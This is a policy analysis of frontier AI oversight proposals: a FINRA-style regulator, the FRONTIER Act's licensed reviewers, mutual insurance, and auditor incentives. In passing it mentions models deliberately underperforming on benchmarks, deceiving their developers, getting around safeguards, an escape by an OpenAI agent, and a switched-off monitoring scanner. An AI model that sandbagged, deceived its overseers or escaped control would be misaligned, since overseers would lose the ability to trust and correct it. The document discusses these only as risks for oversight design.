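In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but said that other questions in frontier AI governance remained unanswered. The accord could not settle the future of the state laws, which he had complained about earlier in the year, because a voluntary document does not preempt them. Signatories still have to follow California's rules, and those of New York and Illinois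 when they take effect.

Critics of self-policing want the law to do more. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks to Americans. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the federal bills, had already objected to the summer framework because she wanted AI governance in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Others have proposed an industry-funded regulator with power over its members. Congress could adopt all four of the accord's layers and still meet much of this criticism by requiring that the auditor's report also go to an agency with the power to act on it.

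## The proposal for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private regulator funded by the US stockbrokers it oversees. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes violations, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the White House was considering its own version. Either could go further than the accord that companies signed in September, because under FINRA a broker cannot choose its examiner and can lose its business for breaking the rules.

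### How FINRA works

Lawyers call a body of this kind a self-regulatory organisation. Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

A firm that trades securities for the American public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA has about 3,300 members, whose fees support roughly 4,000 staff and a budget of more than $1 billion a year. Ten seats on its board go to the industry, one to the chief executive and the rest to public members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). There are currently 12 public members.

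FINRA's board approves a new rule and then files it with the SEC, which must approve it before it takes effect. In June 2026, for example, the board approved the filing of a proposal on remote inspections (FINRA, 2026). The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners check members' records and conduct against these rules. A firm accused of a violation can settle or contest the charge at a hearing. If it loses, it can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to suspension and expulsion, and expulsion puts most brokers out of business. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then the largest penalty FINRA had imposed. A $70 million penalty would deter the AI developer in the earlier example, which saved $20 million by skipping tests, if the chance of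 detection were above about 29 percent.

The SEC supervised less closely at first, because the 1934 law left stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. An August 2026 essay for the Cato Institute describes how gaps in self-regulation became clear over time, until Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975.

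Even so, the SEC found in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had not properly overseen the Nasdaq stock market, which it owned. Market makers, the dealers who quote prices for buying and selling shares, had gained undue influence over the association that was supposed to police them. The settlement imposed 14 requirements, including independent public representation on the board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

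In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to undo part of that settlement by letting industry members outnumber public members on its board by one or two seats. It argues that the association removed the conflict behind the 1996 case when it sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that SEC oversight and FINRA's own independent hearing process would still protect the public. The sale did remove one conflict, but FINRA still regulates the firms that fund it. If Congress modelled an AI regulator on FINRA and wanted a lasting public majority on its board, it would have to require one in the statute.

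Others complain that FINRA is too lenient. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *A FINRA for AI*. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from a harsher view of brokers, but SLCG based its count on public records of complaints, regulatory events and brokers' past employers.

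### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It calls for a federally overseen standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire leading engineers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

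The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Unlike the computing thresholds in the EU and California, this would cover a capable model trained with little computing power, though perhaps only after training had ended. The body would also have to guard against models that deliberately underperformed on the benchmarks.

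At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. It would update its tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

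Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open models. While the tests were still voluntary, a developer could apparently release a model that had failed them. Hassabis does not explain how a developer could appeal a failure in the compulsory stage, when it could try again, or what penalty it would face for releasing the model anyway.

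Thirty days is also a short time for a test that can stop a release. The EU code's usual minimum for an evaluation, 20 business days, would take about four weeks. A developer that received a bad result then would have two days left to repair the model and repeat the test. It could postpone the release, but it would be under commercial pressure not to.

The plan is less useful for internal deployment, because a review before release comes too late to prevent an escape like that of OpenAI's agent. Thomas would address this by requiring models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff will use them.

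The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft were among those who praised the proposal, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. His request for a timetable identifies a weakness in Hassabis's plan, which does not specify who would decide that the tests had become reliable enough. The developers would have an interest in delaying that decision.

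### The version at the White House

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been helping to develop a similar plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, described an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Its supporters hoped to satisfy both banks that feared AI-assisted hacking and developers that wanted clearer rules after the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources did not specify which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or how large a role the SEC would have.

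Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord instead let each company hire its own auditor. By early December the administration had not announced a regulator like FINRA.

An executive order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA. Thomas thinks only a statute could make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding. In the meantime, he suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence. Participating developers could write testing guidelines and submit them for approval to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's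 AI testing centre. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to developers that met the approved guidelines. This would put some pressure on companies with large government contracts, but much less on those that sell mainly to the public.

### How well the comparison holds

There are far fewer frontier developers than brokers, and nobody has settled how to measure whether their models are safe. Most brokers do similar work under rules that have built up over decades, and an examiner can check whether a firm kept enough capital or took money from a customer's account.

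With so few developers as members, the regulator would work differently from FINRA. If six companies funded it equally, losing one would remove a sixth of its budget, whereas losing an average member would barely affect FINRA's. The regulator would also find it harder to threaten expulsion if that would remove a leading model that thousands of businesses use. But rivals would know enough to spot each other's shortcuts. Thomas expects at least one developer to benefit whenever the regulator enforces a particular standard, since compliance costs differ between companies. That seems likely for some rules, but all the developers could still prefer weak enforcement of a rule that was expensive for everyone.

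In a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*) accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but set conditions for it. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi advised the federal standards agency on AI. Hassabis's outline and Thomas's more detailed design meet only some of their conditions:

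| Condition set by Nguyen and colleagues | Hassabis's plan | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Only neutral, non-industry money pays for writing safety standards | Industry provides most of the money | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Companies commit money and model access together for several years, including access to internal models | Voluntary access before release, compulsory later | Compulsory tests, including of models in internal use |
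| Rules for handling classified findings exist before the first such finding | Joint work with federal agencies and national laboratories | Members must be American, partly because foreign staff cannot get security clearances |
| Evaluation becomes a stable profession with rules on conflicts of interest | Enough money to attract leading experts | Pay of about $1 million a year for engineers, and licences for company safety officers |
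| The body certifies processes and continuous monitoring, and admits that early results are provisional | Models pass or fail tests that the body updates often | Audits from data selection to monitoring after release, as well as model tests |
| Allied governments and public interest groups have seats, and protected money pays for studies of effects on rights | Independent experts and open-source representatives have seats | Independent members have a majority, but allies have no reserved seats |

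The sharpest disagreement is over funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let developers pay for shared testing tools, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. Thomas's levy on computing suppliers would make the regulator less dependent on any one developer, since the suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers. But it would only partly separate funding from influence, because Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and sell computing power.

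Immature testing methods are a harder problem, and changing the board or the source of funds would not solve it. Benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the top, and a model can change after the test. If the body certified a model in March and the developer gave it new tools in April, the certificate might no longer be reliable. Certifying processes, which Nguyen and colleagues prefer, deals with this better than a single test before release. But the body could then approve a company that faithfully followed a weak process, as the Illinois audit could, so it would also need to test models and report how uncertain the results were.

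FINRA offers little guidance on secrecy because its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A test of an AI model, however, might reveal a working method of attacking power stations. A regulator with early access to every leading model would also be a major target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the regulator publish simple ratings, give the developer confidential findings, and keep details of dangerous capabilities classified.

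Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects to relying on the industry at all. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, argues that AI companies have to make decisions with the public interest in mind. Supporters of a FINRA-style body can answer that a public agency could reject the body's rules and punish its members directly, so it would not be ordinary self-regulation. In Thomas's design, the agency could also set a deadline for a new rule and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately. This power resembles the threat that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted behind self-regulation, but it depends on an agency that understands the subject and is willing to act.

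Supporters also doubt that an ordinary agency could do the work. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that private laboratories can outbid the government for staff. Member fees would pay for evaluators and equipment, so the regulator would not have to wait for Congress to approve a yearly budget. Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public agency the same advantages, including exemptions from civil service pay limits. He thinks Congress never will, though it has repeatedly granted them to self-regulatory organisations. His case for a private regulator therefore depends more on a prediction about Congress than on any inherent advantage of being private.

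Thomas would build a new regulator in the Commerce Department, around CAISI, to act as supervisor instead of the SEC. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats.

### The constitutional limit on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let private bodies help run a regulatory programme only if public officials keep the final authority. The more a private body can impose on companies without their consent, the more control the government has to keep.

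FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have put it out of business before the SEC reviewed the merits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not do this. The court let FINRA's hearing continue, so the ruling affected when an expulsion could take effect but not most of FINRA's work.

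For AI, the equivalent of expulsion is a decision that keeps a model off the market. Suppose the body fails a model on 25 May that the developer had planned to release on 1 June. If courts applied the reasoning in *Alpine*, the ban might not bind the developer until the supervising agency had reviewed it. A quick review would need staff who could judge the test results within days, but a slow one would either leave a dangerous model on sale or keep a safe one off the market for months. The Cato essay recommends fixed deadlines for the agency and a rule on whether the developer may release the model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

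The essay also argues that loose government supervision of a private regulator may be unconstitutional, while the approvals and appeals that come with close supervision bring back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. The SEC's growing control over brokers' self-regulation shows that the second outcome is realistic. The essay proposes splitting the work among several specialised private bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its field, such as the cybersecurity agency for hacking risks. Private experts would write and run tests, but only a public agency could make the final decision to block a model. Other proposals would have competing private reviewers under a single licensing authority.

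Splitting oversight among agencies suits hacking and biological risks, which already have their own agencies, but no agency is clearly responsible for loss of control over AI. If a model deceived its developer in order to break into another company's servers, two agencies could also each see only part of the problem, and neither might deal with it.

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) makes the broader argument that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, which goes further than the *Alpine* ruling. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, or someone else whom Congress authorises, to appoint the officials who exercise real executive power, and Morgan objects that FINRA's examiners and board members enforce federal law without such appointments. Morgan wrote the paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has also filed a brief against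 FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

Morgan's argument conflicts with one of Thomas's reasons for wanting a private body. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, Thomas no longer expects such agencies to resist political pressure, so he wants a board whose members the president cannot remove. Morgan objects to the arrangement because of that independence. Congress could reduce the legal risk by giving the body only technical work and leaving all binding decisions to appointed officials, but the president would then have more influence over those decisions.

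### Antitrust law and a coordinated slowdown

Federal antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that share a method for detecting deception in their models probably run little risk, but an agreement to delay new models is much riskier because customers lose the benefit of competition. Hassabis's body would involve both kinds of cooperation. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that it should be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

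On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements do not amount to an agreement on their own, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies coordinated. Regular meetings in a voluntary standards body could give future plaintiffs better evidence.

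Government supervision can protect self-regulators from antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had cut off a broker's telephone connections to its members without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commission rates because the SEC supervised them. An AI body would therefore be safer from such claims if a statute gave an agency power over its decisions. It would be most exposed during the voluntary stage that Hassabis wants to begin with.

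Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for companies to exchange test results and warnings, but it would not stop private lawsuits over a slowdown. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination and, until it does, would use the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies that take part in an approved agreement. As in the EU, an order from a public authority would avoid the antitrust problem.

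### A mutual insurer as an alternative

Companies might also police each other if they had to pay for each other's accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), written with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers. A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, so a large claim against one member costs all of them. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research.

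Nuclear power provides a precedent. Reddy describes how American plant operators had to buy the maximum available private insurance and also share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Each operator therefore had a financial interest in how the others ran their reactors. This was one reason the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The insurers also sent their own engineers to look for hazards.

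A simple example shows why the insurer would have to inspect its members. Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping tests, which raises the chance of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point. The expected cost of skipping them is

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

so a developer that had to pay for the whole accident would run the tests. If five members share losses equally, the developer's own part of the expected cost is only $10 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable. The other four members together stand to lose $40 million. They have good reason to demand the test records, and to raise the developer's premium by more than $10 million if it refuses. Pooling makes each company less careful about its own risks and more interested in everyone else's, so the arrangement works only if members can see what the others are doing and act on it.

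Without a pool, a developer may care too little about the largest accidents because it could never pay for them. If it is worth $50 billion and causes $200 billion of damage, the victims bear the other $150 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a related scheme in which every company in an industry would be liable for one member's accident. Victims would have access to more money, and companies would have reason to cooperate on safety instead of racing. They might then set up their own mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

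Developers may not join a mutual voluntarily. A cautious company would not want to insure a reckless one, and a very rich company might prefer to cover its own losses. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. These exclusions may make a mutual more attractive to companies that cannot find cover elsewhere. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the market's growth, though he completed that research before he joined and without the company's funding.

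The insurer would also have reason to be strict only where the law makes its members pay for harm. If courts decided that a developer was not liable for what an autonomous agent did, the other members would lose no money and have little reason to inspect that developer. Nuclear operators had a clear duty to pay for accidents, and they also answered to a federal regulator that could shut their reactors down.

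## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private reviewers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would license private organisations, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to review AI developers and would require the largest developers to hire one. A federal official would receive each review at the same time as the company. Unlike a body modelled on FINRA, an IVO would have no members and write no rules for the industry, and several IVOs could compete for the same work.

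Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed IVOs in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026. The draft would also have formally established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

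### Which developers the bill covers

The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. It then sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development, both counted over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
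|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public safety framework, yearly compliance audit, quarterly summary of risks from internal use, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

The middle tier covers companies that the state laws leave out. The start-up with $300 million in revenue that is exempt from California's fines would count as large once it had spent $1 billion on AI. Fines apply in every tier, so even the smallest frontier developer would face a fine for concealing an incident.

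However, a company has to pass both tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but kept it for its own researchers might have too little revenue to need an IVO, or even to count as large. The official in charge could not correct this, because the bill lets her raise these thresholds and the computing threshold but not lower them.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes any theft of model weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is the same as in New York and Illinois.

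### How a reviewer obtains and loses its licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant submits a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge developers
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- which subcontractors it will use
- the technical qualifications of its staff.

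The Under Secretary grants the licence only if she finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Within 180 days of enactment, she must also write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's funding sources.

An IVO loses its licence if its plan turns out to be misleading, if it departs seriously from the plan, if it stops being independent or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified fail to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs good reason to record problems in writing.

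The bill protects an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except where the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since a single judgment could exceed everything they own. But the protection is so broad that even a careless IVO would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits. An IVO therefore has almost nothing at stake except its licence, which makes the power to revoke it more important.

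The standard itself leaves a lot to the reviewer. Mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model promises benefits worth $100 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers. One IVO might follow the simple reading while another gave more weight to extreme losses, and a developer could choose between them.

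### What an assessment examines and who receives it

The IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and protections are adequate, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. The bill also requires large developers to undergo an annual audit, but that audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether a developer follows its own framework.

Developers must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They can impose security rules, but the IVO's report must describe any serious limit on what it could see. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months.

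The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. If it arrives on 1 March, the developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will correct. The IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough, and the opinion must reach the Under Secretary by 31 March. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report by 31 March. The Under Secretary can review redactions that look too broad. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports.

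An IVO must report within seven days anything it learns that invalidates an earlier finding, such as a new capability that emerged after the assessment. This partly answers the complaint that a certificate may be out of date a month after it is issued.

If Congress passed the July text in March 2027, the first report might not appear until mid-2029. The licensing rules would be due in late August 2027, and if the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO that December, developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

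### What the government can do with the findings

The Under Secretary can order a further assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or to check that a developer made a correction. Fines run up to $1 million per violation and accumulate daily, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can sue for these fines. A developer that saved $20 million by refusing an assessment for 60 days could owe $60 million, so refusing would make financial sense only if the developer thought the chance of a penalty was below one in three.

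In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing a full technical assessment. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Defying an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. The prison term may be the stronger deterrent, because a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day.

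Because a public official makes the final decision, the bill avoids much of the constitutional trouble that a private regulator with the power to ban a model would face. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised restrictions like those of summer 2026, although an official who gave another reason, such as export control, could argue that the clause did not apply.

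There is a gap between the fines for refusing a review and the emergency order. If an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring is inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, the developer must state what it intends to do, and the public can read a summary of the finding. But the July text sets no fine for leaving the problem uncorrected, unless the Under Secretary's rules make the correction compulsory. The middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid are meant for such cases, which are likely to be much more common than emergencies.

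### Preemption, the November revision and the rival bills

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

The July bill narrowed the preemption of state law to new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. This change persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge to back the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The June draft's preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the narrower July clause had no expiry date. A state that developed a better approach to audits could not have required it of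 developers until Congress changed the law. The word "new" was also unclear. A developer could argue that the clause covered every state duty on these subjects, while California could argue that its law was not new because it already existed.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later. The revision does not preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It keeps the IVOs and still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. Dropping preemption probably made the bill more attractive to states and safety groups, but it also removed one of the main things Republicans and developers stood to gain.

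Congress has not voted on either version. LegiScan's September record showed the July bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the July bill passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

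Two other proposals would give government more control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use, require models to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary's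 emergency powers would begin almost immediately. SAFE is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of licensed private reviewers comes from an older proposal for a market in regulation, in which government sets the goal and private regulators compete to reach it. Dean Ball applied the idea to AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a public authority would license private bodies that publish safety standards and certify developers. A developer could choose among these bodies or decline to take part. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

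Private bodies could attract developers by asking less of them. Ball's main safeguard against this is that government licenses the bodies, audits them periodically and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. A certificate is of little use if its issuer may lose its licence, so a cautious developer has a reason to avoid the most lenient body. A private body can also withdraw a certificate from a developer that does not comply, and the legal protection does not cover reckless or deceitful conduct.

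These safeguards work only if the authority can recognise lax certification before a disaster reveals it. Joining is also voluntary, and the developers least worried about lawsuits, who may also be the least careful, have the least reason to do so. The FRONTIER Act keeps the licences and the competition but makes reviews compulsory for the largest companies. It also gives legal protection to the reviewer, rather than shielding the developer from some lawsuits as Ball proposes.

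Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the Act for combining one public standard with competing reviewers who can improve their methods. Competition could plausibly improve methods, since nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for deception. The argument is weaker for the level of acceptable risk, because competition gives reviewers a reason to be lenient.

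### How much a review can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) discusses what a good review needs. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' claims and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an institute that works on such audits.

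The proposal has four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. A first-level audit examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels involve more time and access and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top levels need methods that do not yet exist in reliable form.

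The level of an audit matters when a company announces that it has "passed an audit". Suppose the company promises in its framework that software scans every session of its internal agents. At a low level, an auditor might read the policy, interview the engineers and examine a sample of logs that the company selected. At a higher level, the auditor would draw its own sample from the servers and check whether anyone could have deleted entries. The second audit might reveal that the scanner had been switched off for a month, which the first could easily miss.

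Auditors would therefore need secure access to confidential material, including internal test results and models without their usual safeguards. They could visit the company's premises to examine the most sensitive items. The proposal also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and for work on ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the company. The FRONTIER Act requires broad access and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations. But it has no comparable scale, so two IVOs could report the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. The Under Secretary could fix this through her power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

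A narrower kind of review checks only whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure staff, customers and governments. They also cost money, create security risks and may damage a company's reputation. The paper covers six choices: who reviews, what they may see, how they judge compliance, what they publish, how the findings affect development, and when the review takes place. For each, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

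This flexibility helps developers that want to start voluntarily, but it also lets reluctant ones pick the least demanding option each time. A compliance review, like California's law, gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, so it is sensible that the bill also has an IVO judge the framework itself for the very largest developers.

### When the company chooses and pays its reviewer

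Under the July text, each very large developer hires its own IVO. The bill does not require a fixed term or stop a developer from replacing an IVO that criticises it. Few companies would meet the top threshold, so losing one client could cost an IVO a large part of its income.

An IVO that weighs only money writes an honest but damaging report when

*r* × *V* > *q* × *F*

where *r* is the chance that the government would catch a lenient report and revoke the licence, *V* is the IVO's income from all its clients, *q* is the chance that honesty loses it this client, and *F* is the client's fee. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $10 million a year, and it sees a 40 percent chance that a critical report would lose it one of them. Honesty has an expected cost of $4 million in annual income. If leniency carries a 5 percent chance of losing the licence, its expected cost is only $1.5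 million, and the IVO does better by going easy on the client. The chance of losing the licence would have to exceed about 13 percent to change this.

Professional pride and reputation help, but auditors in other fields have failed despite both. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for auditing its accounts, and it approved accounts that hid the company's financial condition. Congress responded in 2002 by banning most of that extra work, putting independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and creating a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

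An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a larger change. Industrial plants there already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. The researchers left about half under the usual system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more when their readings were accurate.

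Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in their emissions. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, which suggests that the incentives caused the improvement, not the selection of more honest auditors.

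Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most. Better reports therefore changed how plants behaved, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to act on the reports.

The FRONTIER Act adopts one of these features in part:

| Feature in Gujarat | July text of the FRONTIER Act |
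|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No. The developer retains its own IVO |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | No. The developer pays, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come |
| Random re-checks by other staff | In part. The Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment, but the bill does not require any or have her choose cases at random |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No, though an IVO can lose its licence for poor work |

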